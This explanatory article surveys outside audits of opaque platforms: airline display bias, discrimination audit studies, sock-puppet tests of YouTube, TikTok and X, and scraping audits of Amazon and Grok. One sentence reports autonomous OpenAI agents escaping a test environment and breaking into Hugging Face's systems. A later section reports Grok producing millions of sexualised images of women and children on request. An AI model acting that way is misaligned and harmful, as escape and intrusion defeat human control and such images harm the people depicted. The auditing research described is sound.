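# How outsiders audit opaque AI platforms without the operator's cooperation

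## What does it mean to audit an AI platform from the outside?

An outside audit is a systematic test of a platform by people who have no access to its code or internal data and no agreement with the operator, the company that runs it. The auditors work from what any user can observe, such as the order of search results, the videos in a feed, or a chatbot's answers and response times. In *Auditing Algorithms*, Metaxa, Park and colleagues (2021) describe the core of the method as repeatedly querying an algorithm and watching its output to work out how it operates and what effects it has. The problem is older than the web, and one of the first cases concerned airline tickets.

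### The airline that ranked itself first

American Airlines and IBM began work on a computerised booking system in 1951 and launched it in 1960 as SABRE. By the mid-1970s, travel agents across the United States were booking through SABRE terminals, which listed rival airlines' flights alongside American's. Staff at American noticed that agents tended to pick the first flight on the list even when it was not the best one. A group there began choosing sorting rules that favoured American's flights, and called the work "screen science". *Auditing Algorithms* (Sandvig, Hamilton and colleagues, 2014), which gave the field much of its vocabulary, opens with this story.

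An airline that owned a reservation system could favor its own flights with a very simple rule. In *United Air Lines, Inc. v. C.A.B.* (1985), the Seventh Circuit, a federal appeals court, imagined a system owned by United that adds a 30-minute "penalty" to competitors' flights. In the court's example, Frontier has a nonstop from Denver to New York at noon, United has an identical one at 12:25, and a customer asks for a flight around noon. The system treats Frontier's flight as a 12:30 departure and lists United's first. The screen still shows the true times, so an alert agent is not fooled. But the screen had room for only eight flights, and a few such rules could push a better flight onto the next screen, which a busy agent might never open. The judges thought the practice brought the systems' owners millions of dollars in extra revenue.

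Travel agents and rival airlines could not read SABRE's code, but they could see that the flight at the top of its list was often an American Airlines flight that took longer and cost more than the alternatives. Their complaints reached Congress, and in 1982 the Civil Aeronautics Board and the Justice Department began to investigate. American's president, Robert Crandall, told Congress that preferential display was "the competitive raison d'etre" for building the system. In 1984 the Board banned the bias and required each reservation system to disclose its ranking criteria and their weights to anyone who asked.

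The dispute over biased displays continued after the ban. *Statement by Secretary of Transportation Elizabeth Hanford Dole on Computerized Reservation Systems* (1985) announced that American, United and TWA would remove deliberate bias from their displays. A year later other airlines were still alleging it, according to *Airline Competition* (1986), a report by the GAO, Congress's investigative office. After the US airlines had sold their stakes in the systems, the Department of Transportation's *Computer Reservations System (CRS) Regulations* (2004) let the ban lapse on 31 July 2004. The present rule, *Electronic Airline Information Systems* (2016) in the Code of Federal Regulations, allows a display to favour an airline if it discloses the preference prominently. The same rule lets airlines and ticket agents refuse "screen scraping", the automated copying of their web pages, so anyone checking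 for an undisclosed preference is in much the same position as the travel agents were.

### Testing for discrimination, one difference at a time

The agents had noticed something, but noticing is weak evidence when the bias is subtle or when every user sees a different page. Social scientists had faced the same difficulty with landlords and employers, who seldom admit to discriminating. So they used audit studies, in which they sent people who differed in one respect to the same place with the same request and compared what each person got.

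*Measuring Racial Discrimination in American Housing Markets* (Wienk, Reid and colleagues, 1979) reports a national test that the US housing department, HUD, commissioned in 1977. About 300 white and 300 Black testers worked in matched pairs across 40 metropolitan areas. Partners were the same sex and as similar as possible in age, general appearance, income and family size. They visited the same agent one after the other, asked for identical housing, and filled in separate forms without comparing notes. The project ran 3,264 paired visits.

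When Wienk and colleagues counted the apartments that rental agents volunteered, the white tester heard of more in 42 per cent of visits, the Black tester heard of more in 18 per cent, and there was no difference in 40 per cent. Some gaps have nothing to do with race, because someone may rent an apartment between two visits or an agent may forget one. Subtracting the 18 from the 42 gives a net difference of 24 points, which is a fairer guide to discrimination than the 42. On their main index of housing availability, the researchers put discrimination at 27 per cent in rentals and 15 per cent in sales. At the rental rate, a Black person who visited four agents had a 72 per cent chance of meeting discrimination at least once.

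Sandvig and colleagues credit HUD's economists with inventing the audit study, though the Montreal AI Ethics Institute traces it to activist research in the 1940s and 1950s. HUD's *Housing Discrimination Research* lists national paired tests, about one a decade since the late 1970s.

No two human testers are identical, and they may act differently because they know what the study is for. In a 2004 paper, *Are Emily and Greg More Employable Than Lakisha and Jamal?*, the economists Bertrand and Mullainathan avoided both problems by using fictitious résumés. They sent nearly 5,000 in response to more than 1,300 job advertisements in Boston and Chicago, and randomly assigned each résumé a name common among white or Black Americans. Applicants with white-sounding names needed to send about ten résumés to get one callback, compared with about fifteen for those with Black-sounding names.

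Randomly assigning names to résumés supports a claim about cause that a comparison of real applicants would not. Employers see more of real applicants than researchers do, so applicants who look alike to a researcher may look quite different to an employer. If such a hidden difference is correlated with race and also affects hiring, the researcher cannot separate the two effects, a problem statisticians call confounding. In the experiment, the same résumé went out sometimes under one name and sometimes under the other, so strong résumés could be concentrated under one name only by chance. Researchers can calculate how large a difference chance is likely to produce and attribute a larger one to the name.

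Strictly, Bertrand and Mullainathan measured the effect of names, not of race. Employers might also have taken "Lakisha" as a sign of social class. Bertrand and Mullainathan used birth records to compare mothers' education for each name with callbacks and found little relationship, which eases this concern but doesn't remove the general problem. An auditor who gives a test account an age or a taste in news faces it too, because the platform may be reacting to something else that the choice signals.

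Early audit studies measured a whole market rather than the conduct of particular landlords. Later ones can distinguish between companies. For *Systemic Discrimination Among Large U.S. Employers*, economists sent more than 83,000 applications to 108 large firms. Black-sounding names lowered the chance of contact by 2.1 percentage points on average, and the gap varied substantially between firms. Platform audits often focus on a single company. Sandvig and colleagues point out that Google's share of searches reached 98 per cent in some countries, so a study of "search engines" there is a study of Google. They expected such audits to resemble investigative reporting, with a target that has both a motive and the means to resist.

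### Five designs

Sandvig and colleagues set out five ways to apply the audit to algorithms. Only the code audit, in which researchers obtain and read the algorithm itself, needs the operator's help or a law that compels disclosure, as the 1984 airline rule did. Even then, reading the code may not settle whether an algorithm discriminates, because programmers don't label discrimination in the code and a harmful result may appear only with a particular set of data. Reddit had published part of its ranking code, and expert programmers still disagreed in public about what that part did. In *Problematic Machine Behavior*, a review of 62 algorithm audits, Bandy (2021) judged the code audit under-explored even though more influential algorithms had become open source.

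A noninvasive user audit asks a platform's users what they saw, without the researcher interacting with the platform. It is unlikely to break any terms of service. But the researcher changes nothing and assigns nothing at random, so confounding can distort the results. If poorer users get worse search results, the cause might be the ranking or what they search for. People also misremember, and on some survey questions the error rate has reached 50 per cent. Sandvig and colleagues suggested that saved pages and browser plug-ins would reduce that error. Researchers now call it data donation when users hand over such records of what a platform showed them.

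In a scraping audit, a program sends the platform many queries and stores the responses. A journalist at *The Atlantic* used such a program to step through Netflix's web addresses and counted 76,897 "micro-genres" of film. The method is good at showing what a platform publishes but gives little evidence of why, because here too the auditor randomises nothing.

The sock puppet audit most closely resembles the résumé study. The researcher uses programs to pose as users, usually through fake accounts, and decides exactly how those users differ. Researchers can give a sock puppet traits that real people would hesitate to discuss with them, such as being HIV-positive. The method also feeds false data into a live system, which raises ethical questions about deception. Sandvig and colleagues doubted the design would be practical in many important cases because they feared US anti-hacking law forbade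 it.

They preferred the crowdsourced audit, in which paid or volunteer humans do what the programs would have done, even though it costs more. Its advantage was mainly legal, since using a program that acted like a person looked illegal and hiring a person to do the same work did not. They admitted that this distinction seemed absurd.

Researchers went on to use sock puppets anyway. *WEIRD Audits?* (Urman, Makhortykh and Hannak, 2024) reviews 176 audits of online platforms. By the time of that review, sock puppets had become hard to distinguish from scrapers, because modern websites are so complicated that even a simple scraper often has to operate a browser as a person would. Urman and colleagues instead sort audits by whether the researchers modeled a user with particular characteristics or collected the platform's output without modeling any particular user.

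### What an outsider can see

All these designs except the code audit rely on black-box access. The auditor can send inputs and see outputs, but cannot see the code, the internal data or the model's weights (the learned numbers that determine its answers). White-box access lets the auditor see the model's internals, and grey-box access falls between the two. Vadlamani, Srinivasan and Parthasarathy (2026), in *Towards Auditing AI Systems in the Wild*, place outside researchers and civil-society groups at the black-box level and an operator's own teams at the white-box level.

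Casper, Bucknall and Chan (2024) argue in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* that outsiders are at a considerable disadvantage, because auditors with white-box access can mount stronger attacks on a model and interpret its workings more thoroughly, and those who can also see documents and training data know better where to look. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) treats black-box access as the minimum for an audit and makes the best case for it. An AI system is easy to query repeatedly, the method works whatever is inside the system, and the answers are evidence about the system itself rather than a description of it.

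That last advantage is lost if the operator can recognise the auditor and answer differently. In *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026) roughly measured the trade-off between these three resources. They trained small neural networks as auditors and varied how much each could see, how many queries it could make and how large it was. For estimating a model's unequal treatment of two groups, more queries and a larger auditor helped more than deeper access. For detecting whether a developer had swapped in the answer to a different input, access was decisive. Both tasks tested small classifiers built for the experiment, so the pattern may not fully apply to a commercial system. Still, it suggests that outsiders are better placed to measure bias than to detect deliberate deceit.

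Inside access has its own limits, because the operator sets the terms. Goyal and colleagues describe an investigation that took place after autonomous OpenAI agents escaped a test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The only outside investigators were three researchers, who spent six days at OpenAI's offices on seven questions agreed beforehand. They could not query the main model involved, and OpenAI could redact non-public information from their report.

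Black-box auditors sometimes learn from more than the text of an answer. In computer security, a side channel is, strictly, a leak through a by-product of a computation, such as the time it takes. For example, a service that answers a repeated question faster than a new one has probably stored something. More loosely, the term covers any public trace from which an outsider can infer hidden behaviour, including the phrases a search box suggests or the wording typical of one model.

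### Feeds and model services

Urman and colleagues' test also helps to separate two kinds of target. A video site or social network personalises what it shows each account, based on who seems to be watching and what they did before, so an auditor has to compare accounts that have histories. The auditor must build each history and cannot easily reset it to try again.

A model service answers requests, often through an API, the interface that lets one program call another. *Robust Decentralized Fairness Auditing* (2026) gives the example of a platform that uses a language model to sort cases into two classes, such as "approve" and "reject". The auditor compares how often two groups of people get the favourable answer, and the model passes if the estimated gap is within a tolerance set by whoever commissioned the audit. This calculation requires only the questions and answers. An auditor can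 usually ask the same question a thousand times without earlier requests affecting later answers, though the answers may still vary because language models commonly pick their words partly at random. Some products belong to both kinds, such as a chatbot that answers requests but also remembers a user's earlier conversations.

### Telling a finding from luck

With either target, the auditor sees only a sample of the accounts or answers the system could produce, and a small sample can mislead. In the 1977 housing test, the national figures were reliable, but the true discrimination rate in one metropolitan area, reported as 30 per cent, could have been anywhere from 3 to 57 per cent.

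In an invented example, an auditor suspects that a video platform shows loan advertisements more often to young users. She opens 100 otherwise identical accounts and randomly assigns 50 a stated age of 20 and the other 50 a stated age of 60. A week later, 30 of the young accounts and 20 of the older ones have seen a loan advertisement. This gap could be due to chance, because even if age made no difference, the random split alone would produce a gap at least this wide about seven times in a hundred.

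Whether she should report the difference depends on the false alarm rate she chose in advance, which is how often she is willing to report a difference when none exists. A common choice is 5%, and by that standard she should not report it.

She may have missed a real difference. Power is the chance that a test detects a difference that exists. Suppose the platform shows the advertisement to 60 per cent of young accounts and 40 per cent of older ones. With 50 accounts in each group, her test would miss that gap about half the time. With 200 in each, it would find the gap more than 95 per cent of the time. So a small audit that finds no difference is only weak evidence that none exists.

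More accounts would not fix a bad design, however. If she had opened all the young accounts on phones and all the older ones on laptops, device would be a confounder, and ten thousand accounts would only measure the combined effect of age and device more precisely.

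## What can fake accounts show about a recommendation system?

A recommendation system selects the videos or posts each user sees. Researchers can test one with fake accounts, called sock puppets. They create the accounts, give each a history, record what the platform shows it, classify that material and compare the results across groups of accounts.

Critics had accused YouTube of leading viewers down "rabbit holes" towards ever more extreme videos. *Auditing YouTube's recommendation system for ideologically congenial, extreme, and problematic recommendations* (Haroon, Wojcieszak and colleagues, 2023) tested this with 100,000 sock puppets, automated browsers that never signed in. Each sock puppet watched 100 videos from one of five political categories, ranging from very left to very right. The researchers then recorded its YouTube homepage and had it follow the "up next" recommendation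 20 times in a row.

The homepage had clearly adjusted to the sock puppets' politics. Its first video was very right-wing for 65.5 per cent of the very-right sock puppets and very left-wing for 58 per cent of the very-left ones. There was much less evidence that recommendations grew more extreme as the sock puppets followed them. On a scale from −1 (very left) to +1 (very right), the average like-minded video moved only from +0.77 to +0.79 along the very-right trail, and from −0.75 to −0.79 along the very-left one. The share of recommendations from channels that earlier researchers had listed as conspiratorial, extremist or otherwise problematic rose from 1.2 per cent to a peak of 2.5 per cent, though 36 per cent of the sock puppets encountered at least one. All these figures describe a viewer who accepts every recommendation, which real viewers need not do.

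Haroon and colleagues also saw signs of a right-wing bias, but in the same year a team at NYU Abu Dhabi reported a left-leaning skew on YouTube. That team then studied TikTok, as it describes in *Auditing TikTok's Algorithm During the Most Consequential Election of Our Lives*.

### The TikTok audit, step by step

*Nature* published the TikTok results in May 2026 as *Systematic partisan content skews in TikTok during the 2024 US elections* (Ibrahim, Jang and colleagues, 2026). TikTok suits this kind of test because its main feed, For You, plays one recommended video after another. The preprint, *TikTok's recommendations skewed towards Republican content during the 2024 U.S. presidential race* (Ibrahim, Jang and colleagues, 2025), contrasts this with YouTube, where viewers mostly pick the next video themselves. TikTok users can influence the next video only indirectly, for example by liking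 or sharing what they see. So if two accounts get different videos, the users' own choices explain less of the difference than they would on YouTube.

Every week from 30 April to early November 2024, the team created 21 accounts with stated ages between 22 and 24. Eighteen had a Democratic or a Republican history, six each in New York, Texas and Georgia. The other three, all in Georgia, had no political history and served as a comparison group. The team made the accounts look ordinary to TikTok.

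The accounts spent one day building a watch history, in what the researchers call the conditioning stage. Each partisan account watched up to 400 videos, for one minute each, from eight channels that supported one party. A popular channel might affect the feed more than an obscure one, so the researchers chose pairs of Democratic and Republican channels with similar numbers of followers and likes.

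An auditor also needs to know whether the history has had any effect. If two groups of accounts see the same things, the platform may be treating them alike, or it may not have registered the difference between them. *Auditing Algorithmic Personalization in TikTok Comment Sections* (2026), a study with 25 sock puppets, checked the videos TikTok recommended to each account to confirm that the account had picked up the intended political leaning. Ibrahim and colleagues used their comparison group of accounts without a history for this check. Both Democratic and Republican accounts received more material from their own side than the comparison group did.

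For the next six days, each account passively watched its For You feed while the researchers logged the videos. They attempted 567 week-long runs and kept 323. TikTok suspended some accounts, and internet failures ended other runs, including several weeks of runs in Texas. To keep the comparison fair, the researchers paired Democratic and Republican accounts from the same state and week, cut the longer record to the length of the shorter one, and dropped pairs with fewer than 150 videos per account. Their preregistered plan had set that minimum at 500, which proved too optimistic.

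The remaining runs yielded 284,093 recommendations of 176,252 different videos. The researchers classified videos by their subtitles, which were available for 40,264 of them. Three language models judged whether each video was political and which party it supported or attacked, and the majority decided. Politics students labelled 500 transcripts by hand as a check on the models. Samples of videos without subtitles contained fewer political videos, but the partisan balance among those was similar. Only 7,767 videos supported or attacked a party, so the evidence about partisanship comes from a small fraction of the recommended videos.

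To compare the groups, the researchers scored each account's feed from −1 to +1. The score was the share of the feed's political videos that favoured Republicans minus the share that favoured Democrats, counting an attack on one party as support for the other. If TikTok treated the two parties symmetrically, Democratic accounts would score as far below zero as Republican accounts scored above it.

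Republican accounts received about 11.5 per cent more own-side material than Democratic accounts, and Democratic accounts received about 7.5 per cent more material from the other side. These figures are best read as percentage points, as a hypothetical example shows. Suppose 80 per cent of a Republican account's political videos favour Republicans and 10 per cent favour Democrats. Subtracting the Democratic share from the Republican share gives a score of +0.70. With gaps of the reported size, a Democratic account would get 68.5 per cent own-side and 17.5 per cent other-side videos, for a score of −0.51. The two scores differ in size by 0.19, which is close to the skew of about 0.2 that Ibrahim and colleagues report.

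Most of the second gap comes from videos that criticised the account's own party. These made up 14.2 per cent of the partisan videos shown to Democratic accounts and 5.8 per cent of those shown to Republican accounts. Videos praising the other party were rare in both groups, at 2.9 and 2.3 per cent respectively.

Feeds on both sides also became more partisan as the election approached. But each account lasted only a week, so this trend compares new accounts in May with new accounts in October. It reflects a change in what TikTok recommended to new users and isn't evidence that individual users' feeds became more partisan the longer they used the app. Within a single run, the frequency of political videos rose sharply after the conditioning stage and then fell, but stayed well above the comparison group's level.

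### Where the skew might come from

A skew like this could arise without any political preference in TikTok's ranking if Republican videos were simply more popular and the system promoted popular videos. Ibrahim and colleagues tested this explanation with 48 models of what TikTok would recommend if it relied on public popularity figures alone (the paper's main text gives 48, its methods section 39). A typical model drew at random from the videos the sock puppets had seen up to a given week, favouring those with more likes. The researchers repeated the draw 100 times and measured its political lean. The real skew was well above what any model produced, and many of the models leaned Democratic.

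This suggests that popularity doesn't fully explain the skew. However, the models only reshuffle videos that TikTok had already recommended to the test accounts, so they can't show how much Republican and Democratic material was on the whole platform. They also leave out data TikTok doesn't publish, such as how long people watch each video. The researchers calculated that, to explain the skew, an unpublished measure would have to favour Republican videos 9.4 times as strongly as their combined public measure did.

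The histories may also have differed in more than party. Eight of the 12 Democratic channels used for conditioning belonged to office holders, whereas the Republican channels more often belonged to independent creators. TikTok's recommendations might therefore have partly reflected a taste for independent creators. Ibrahim and colleagues list this possible confounder among their limitations.

The researchers also surveyed 1,008 American TikTok users about how their feeds had changed since March 2024. Republicans were more likely than Democrats to report an increase in material from their own side, which the researchers take as support for the audit. This support is weak, partly because the respondents came from an online panel and 55 per cent of them were Republicans. More importantly, Donald Trump won the election and returned to office during the year the survey covered, so Republicans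 might have noticed more videos favouring their side even on a platform that treated both parties equally.

The *Nature* version is worded more carefully than the preprint, which reported "a significant Republican bias in TikTok's recommendation algorithm". In *Nature*, the same researchers describe a skew in the recommendations and say they cannot tell from their data whether algorithmic rules, the supply of videos or some other factor produced it. In their informal account of the project, they add that the findings do not show that TikTok skewed its recommendations on purpose.

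TikTok had by then rejected several smaller audits. Brussels Signal's *Flawed methods or right wing tilt* (2025) reports the company's objections to studies of elections in Romania, Poland and Germany, each of which used between three and nine accounts. A TikTok spokesperson said the conclusions of one study, by the campaign group Global Witness, "do not accurately reflect how our recommendation system actually works". The complaint about sample size has little force against the 323 runs in the *Nature* study. The broader complaint, that the findings don't reflect how the system works, is harder to dismiss, because the study's accounts were at most a week old, represented users in their early twenties, and were used only to watch videos. TikTok could show whether the findings hold for real users with data on their feeds, which outsiders do not have. The researchers could not extend their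 data past 11 November 2024, when TikTok stepped up its detection of automated accounts.

### Separating who a user is from what a user does

In the TikTok audit, the viewing history was the thing under test. Other audits ask about an attribute, such as whether a platform treats a user differently because she is 55. Morosini, Cen and colleagues (2026), in *Using AI Agents to Automate Black-Box Audits of Personalization Algorithms at Scale*, argue that existing designs struggle with such questions because they change the user's behaviour along with the attribute. They define the quantity they want to measure as:

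E[Y | S = s₁, π] − E[Y | S = s₀, π]

Y is the outcome for one account, such as the share of posts in its feed that are political. S is a signal that the platform can see or infer, such as the user's stated age, and s₁ and s₀ are two values of it, say 55 and 25. π is the account's policy, a complete rule for how it reacts to any post. E means the expected value, or the average over many repetitions, and the vertical bar means "given". The first term is the average political share for accounts that state an age of 55 and follow policy π. The second is the average for accounts that state an age of 25 and follow the same policy. Because the policy is the same, the difference must come from how the platform responds to the stated age.

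Audits with scripted accounts often measure something else. Suppose a researcher writes a script for a 25-year-old who likes posts about video games, and another for a 55-year-old who likes posts about pensions. Political posts make up 20 per cent of the first feed and 30 per cent of the second. The ten-point gap is

E[Y | S = 55, π₁] − E[Y | S = 25, π₀]

where π₁ is the older user's script and π₀ the younger user's. Now imagine a third account that states an age of 55 but follows the younger script, and suppose its feed is 21 per cent political. Then the stated age explains one point of the gap and the behaviour explains nine. Without that third account, the researcher cannot divide the ten points between them.

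A researcher could avoid this confusion by running the same script on accounts of both ages, much as Bertrand and Mullainathan put different names on the same résumé. But simple scripts imitate people poorly. *Auditing Political Exposure Bias* (Ye, Luceri and Ferrara, 2024), which covers X during the same election, used 120 sock puppets whose political leaning was set by the accounts they followed and which were otherwise passive. Morosini and colleagues wanted accounts that responded believably to each post, and by the same rule whatever age they stated, so they had a language model, OpenAI's GPT-4o, operate them.

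The researchers wrote 14 personas, which are descriptions of invented people. Each had an age, gender, race, education and home city based on US census data, and one of nine political types defined by the Pew Research Center. The researchers created 80 accounts for each persona, 1,120 in all, and made them look ordinary. Within each persona, they randomly chose 20 accounts to keep the original profile, 20 to show a different age, 20 a different gender and 20 a different location. Whenever an account was shown a post, GPT-4o used the post and the persona's description to choose whether to like the post, follow its author, read the replies or ignore it. The accounts ran from 5 to 28 November 2024 and logged more than 200,000 views of posts.

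This comparison works even if GPT-4o doesn't behave like a real 55-year-old, because the same model with the same description operates both accounts. The accounts may still act differently if X shows them different posts, and their actions then affect what X shows next. The formula counts these later effects as part of the platform's response.

Each account gave X a date of birth but suggested a gender only through its display name, and nobody outside X can check whether the recommendation system inferred gender from that name.

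### Comparing two feeds on one account

Each account browsed two feeds on X. The For You feed is ranked by an algorithm, while the Following feed lists posts from the accounts a user follows, newest first. The amplification ratio measures how much more common a kind of post is in For You than in Following. For example, if political posts made up 12 per cent of an account's Following feed and 18 per cent of its For You feed, dividing 18 by 12 and subtracting 1 would give 0.5, or an amplification of +50 per cent. Zero would mean that political posts were equally common in both feeds, and a negative figure would mean that they were rarer in For You.

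The table gives the figures that Morosini and colleagues found for X. The last column multiplies them out.

| Kind of post | Share of Following feed | Amplification | 95% confidence interval | Implied share of For You feed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Political | 38.0% | +14.2% | +9.1% to +19.8% | 43.4% |
| Right-leaning | 14.9% | +23.3% | +15.8% to +31.9% | 18.4% |
| Left-leaning | 6.5% | −6.1% | −14.6% to +2.1% | 6.1% |
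| Toxic | 3.9% | +39.2% | +14.4% to +69.7% | 5.4% |
| Polarizing | 14.0% | +32.3% | +23.7% to +41.6% | 18.5% |
| From widely followed authors | 64.5% | +3.4% | −6.1% to +16.7% | 66.7% |

A ratio can make a small change look large. Toxic posts were rare to begin with, so an increase of about 1.5 percentage points in their share gave them the highest amplification in the table. The share of political posts rose by more than five points, but their amplification ratio was much lower.

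The averages also don't show how results differed between left- and right-leaning personas. The system amplified toxic posts by 80 per cent for left-leaning personas, with no clear change for right-leaning ones. It amplified right-leaning posts about equally for both groups, by 22 and 25 per cent. Left-leaning posts barely changed for left-leaning personas and fell by 17 per cent for right-leaning ones. A system that only matched people with views they already held would have amplified left-leaning posts for left-leaning personas.

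These results don't isolate the effect of X's ranking, because the two feeds draw on different pools of posts. The Following feed is limited to accounts the user has chosen, while For You adds posts from strangers. If strangers' posts lean further right, For You will too, even if X ranks them at random. The ratio therefore measures what changes when a user switches between the feeds. The Following feed also partly depended on X's recommendations, because GPT-4o chose which accounts to follow from a list that X suggested.

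### Did age, gender or location matter?

To test whether X responded to the changed profiles, the researchers calculated the difference between each account's two feeds and compared it across profiles. They first averaged over all 14 personas and found no effect that remained statistically significant after correcting for the number of tests. Three signals and six kinds of post gave 18 estimates, two of which passed the usual 5% threshold before the correction. In those two, an older stated age added 0.8 percentage points to the excess of toxic posts in For You, and a more urban location reduced the excess of polarizing posts by 1.6 points. With 18 tests at that threshold, about one would pass on average even if no effect existed.

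These results make a large average effect unlikely but don't rule out a small one. For political posts, for instance, the effect of an older stated age could plausibly be anywhere from a 1.3-point drop to a 2.7-point rise.

An average near zero could also hide effects that run in opposite directions for different personas. When Morosini and colleagues estimated each persona separately, 26 of 252 results were significant at the 5% level, about twice as many as chance would produce. When they tested all the personas together, they could reject the hypothesis that the signals had no effect for each of the six kinds of post. So X probably responds to these signals for some users. But 20 accounts per group are too few to identify those users reliably, and the researchers call this part of their analysis exploratory.

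### Testing the "Not Interested" button

Sock puppets can also test whether a platform's own controls work. TikTok lets users mark a video "Not Interested", but some complain that this does little. Kaplan, Patel and colleagues (2026) tested that complaint in *When 'For You' Isn't For You*. They could not reset an account to try a different reaction, so they found a way to copy its viewing history to new accounts, so that several could start from the same point. In a trial run, TikTok offered four copies about as many cooking videos as it offered the original.

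In the first experiment, accounts with a history of watching cooking videos each went through another 200 recommendations. Cooking made up 30.5 per cent of the feed for accounts that kept watching such videos and 16 per cent for accounts that skipped them. It made up 4.75 per cent for accounts that marked them "Not Interested", even though these accounts watched each video before marking it. That share was not significantly different from the share in accounts with no history of watching cooking videos.

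The researchers then ran a longer version of the experiment 15 times, five times each for cooking, fitness and sports betting. Marking videos reduced the topic significantly more than skipping them in ten of the 15 runs. Some of the accounts then went back to watching the topic. It returned in 11 of the 15 runs for accounts that had previously only skipped such videos, meaning that they saw significantly more of it than accounts that went on skipping. For accounts that had marked the videos, it returned in five runs. Kaplan and colleagues call this return a relapse and worry about people who are trying to give up gambling, though a system that responds to renewed interest is also working as TikTok describes.

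These tallies are less certain than they look, because the statistical test treats every video as a separate observation. It compares 400 videos from two accounts with 400 from two others for marking against skipping, and 200 videos from one account with 200 from another for each relapse. Successive videos in a feed are not independent, because each depends partly on how the account reacted to earlier ones, so the test probably finds differences too readily. This matters little for a fall as large as that from 30.5 to 4.75 per cent, but it could change the count of runs.

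The users who complain may still be right. The sock puppets chose "Not Interested" on every video they recognised as on the topic, over runs of 200 videos, and TikTok places that option in the share menu or behind a long press. Few people are likely to be that persistent. Kaplan and colleagues also note that even a real reduction may fall short of what a user expects from the words "Not Interested".

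## What can be learned by collecting a platform's public output in bulk?

A scraping audit counts what a platform publishes, whereas an audit with fake accounts tests how the platform responds to a given kind of user. Scraping results are better evidence of how common something is than of what caused it.

The journalist Alexis Madrigal used a short script to count 76,897 film "micro-genres" on Netflix, as he explained in New Hampshire Public Radio's *Netflix Built Its Microgenres By Staring Into The American Soul* (2014). A friend had noticed that Netflix numbered the web addresses of its categories in sequence. Madrigal typed in the first few, then tried number 10,000 to see whether the list went that far, and found "Japanese Horror Movies From The 1960s". His script copied the rest in a little over 20 hours.

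Because Madrigal copied the whole list, his total has no sampling error. He could also see patterns in it. The word "romantic" appeared in 5,272 categories, and the actor with the most categories of his own was Raymond Burr, the star of *Perry Mason*. Madrigal couldn't tell from the list why Burr came first, and even the Netflix executive who created the system was baffled. The list also didn't show how many subscribers had ever been offered a given category.

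Most platforms are too big to copy whole, so researchers take a sample. A sample can only represent the material it was drawn from, which statisticians call the sampling frame. If the frame leaves out much of what people see, a larger sample will not help.

### Who comes first on Amazon?

*How We Analyzed Amazon's Treatment of Its "Brands" in Search Results* (2021), by the news outlet The Markup, examined whether Amazon ranks its own products above those of competitors. The reporters assembled 11,342 popular searches from the suggestions in retailers' search boxes and from lists that Amazon gives its sellers. On 21 January 2021, a program ran all the searches from Washington, D.C., without logging in, and saved the first page of results for each. The reporters kept the 3,492 searches whose first page included a product from an Amazon brand or a brand sold only on Amazon.

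In those searches, Amazon's products made up 5.8 per cent of the listings but appeared first 19.5 per cent of the time. Competing brands made up 76.9 per cent of the listings and appeared first 20.8 per cent of the time. Paid advertisements appeared first in the remaining searches.

Amazon's products came first in one in five of the searches where Amazon had a product on the page. Across all 11,342 searches, they came first in about 6 per cent. Including the 7,850 searches without an Amazon product would also lower Amazon's share of the listings in roughly the same proportion, so its products would still be over-represented at the top.

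To test whether Amazon's products came first because they were better or more popular, The Markup trained a statistical model to predict which of the top two unpaid listings Amazon had put first. The model used star ratings, reviews, brand ownership and other features, and was right 73.2 per cent of the time. Its accuracy fell to 63.5 per cent without brand ownership, and removing any other feature made much less difference. So ratings and reviews don't explain the pattern well. Price might explain it, but the model left it out. Returns, clicks or full sales figures might too, but outsiders cannot see them.

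Amazon told The Markup, "We do not favor our store brand products through search." It said that listings labelled "featured from our brands" were "merchandising placements" and not search results. The distinction matters because 83.9 per cent of the Amazon products in first place carried that label. Without those placements, Amazon's products came first in only about 3 per cent of searches, although removing a placement would move the next listing into first place, and some of those listings might also be Amazon's. The Markup included the placements because they appeared in the grid labelled as search results in the page's source code. The count is therefore good evidence of what shoppers saw at the top of the page, but weaker evidence about the formula that ranks everything else.

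The results shown to a program that never logs in may also differ from those shown to typical shoppers. In *Self-Preferencing at Amazon*, Farronato, Fradkin and MacKay avoided this problem by having a panel of shoppers install a browser extension that recorded their searches. Amazon's brands ranked higher than similar products in those searches too, with a boost 30 to 60 per cent as large as the one sponsored products received.

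### Counting Grok's images

Anyone on X can get a public reply from Grok, a chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI, by mentioning its account in a post. In late December 2025, users began asking it to alter photographs of women and children to undress them or put them in bikinis. Outsiders could collect Grok's replies because they were public. On 31 December, Musk shared a Grok image of himself in a bikini. *Elon Musk's Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images* (Conger, Freedman and Thompson, 2026) reports that Grok posted more than 4.4 million images over the next nine days, up from 311,762 in the previous nine.

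In *Grok Unleashed*, an early count published by the research group AI Forensics, Bouchaud (2026) collected 20,000 of the images and used Google's Gemini model to classify whether each showed a person in "minimal attire", such as underwear or a bikini. Bouchaud checked 100 images by hand and found similar proportions, though a check that small can confirm a figure near 50 per cent only to within about ten percentage points. Bouchaud made no claim about images outside the collection.

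Conger and colleagues, writing for the *New York Times*, used one AI model to find images containing women and another to judge whether they were sexual, then reviewed a selection by hand. The Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH), which Musk had sued over an earlier collection of X data, randomly sampled 20,000 images. It counted an image as sexualised if it showed someone in a sexual position, in revealing clothing such as underwear or swimwear, or covered in fluid meant to look sexual.

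Fontana, Rahimzadeh and Zannettou (2026) later used a much narrower definition in *@Grok Put Her in a Bunny Suit*. They looked only for conversations in which a user explicitly asked for an intimate image of a real person and Grok produced one. X had refused to give them data, so they repeatedly sampled the public page that lists Grok's latest replies.

| Count | Dates of posts | Sample | What it counted | Share |
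|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bouchaud | 25 December to 1 January | 20,000 images | People in minimal attire | 53% |
| Conger and colleagues | 1 to 7 January | 525,000 images | Sexualised images of women | At least 41% |
| CCDH | 29 December to 8 January | 20,000 images | Sexualised images of men, women or children | 65% |
| Fontana and colleagues | 19 February to 27 March | 50,041 conversations with images | Intimate images of real people, made on request | About 3% |

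The three early counts are closer than they look. Women made up 81 per cent of the people in minimal attire in Bouchaud's sample, and 81 per cent of 53 per cent is 43 per cent, close to the *Times* figure for women alone. But the counts classified pictures without establishing whether the person shown was real or had agreed, so they would include a user's own swimsuit picture.

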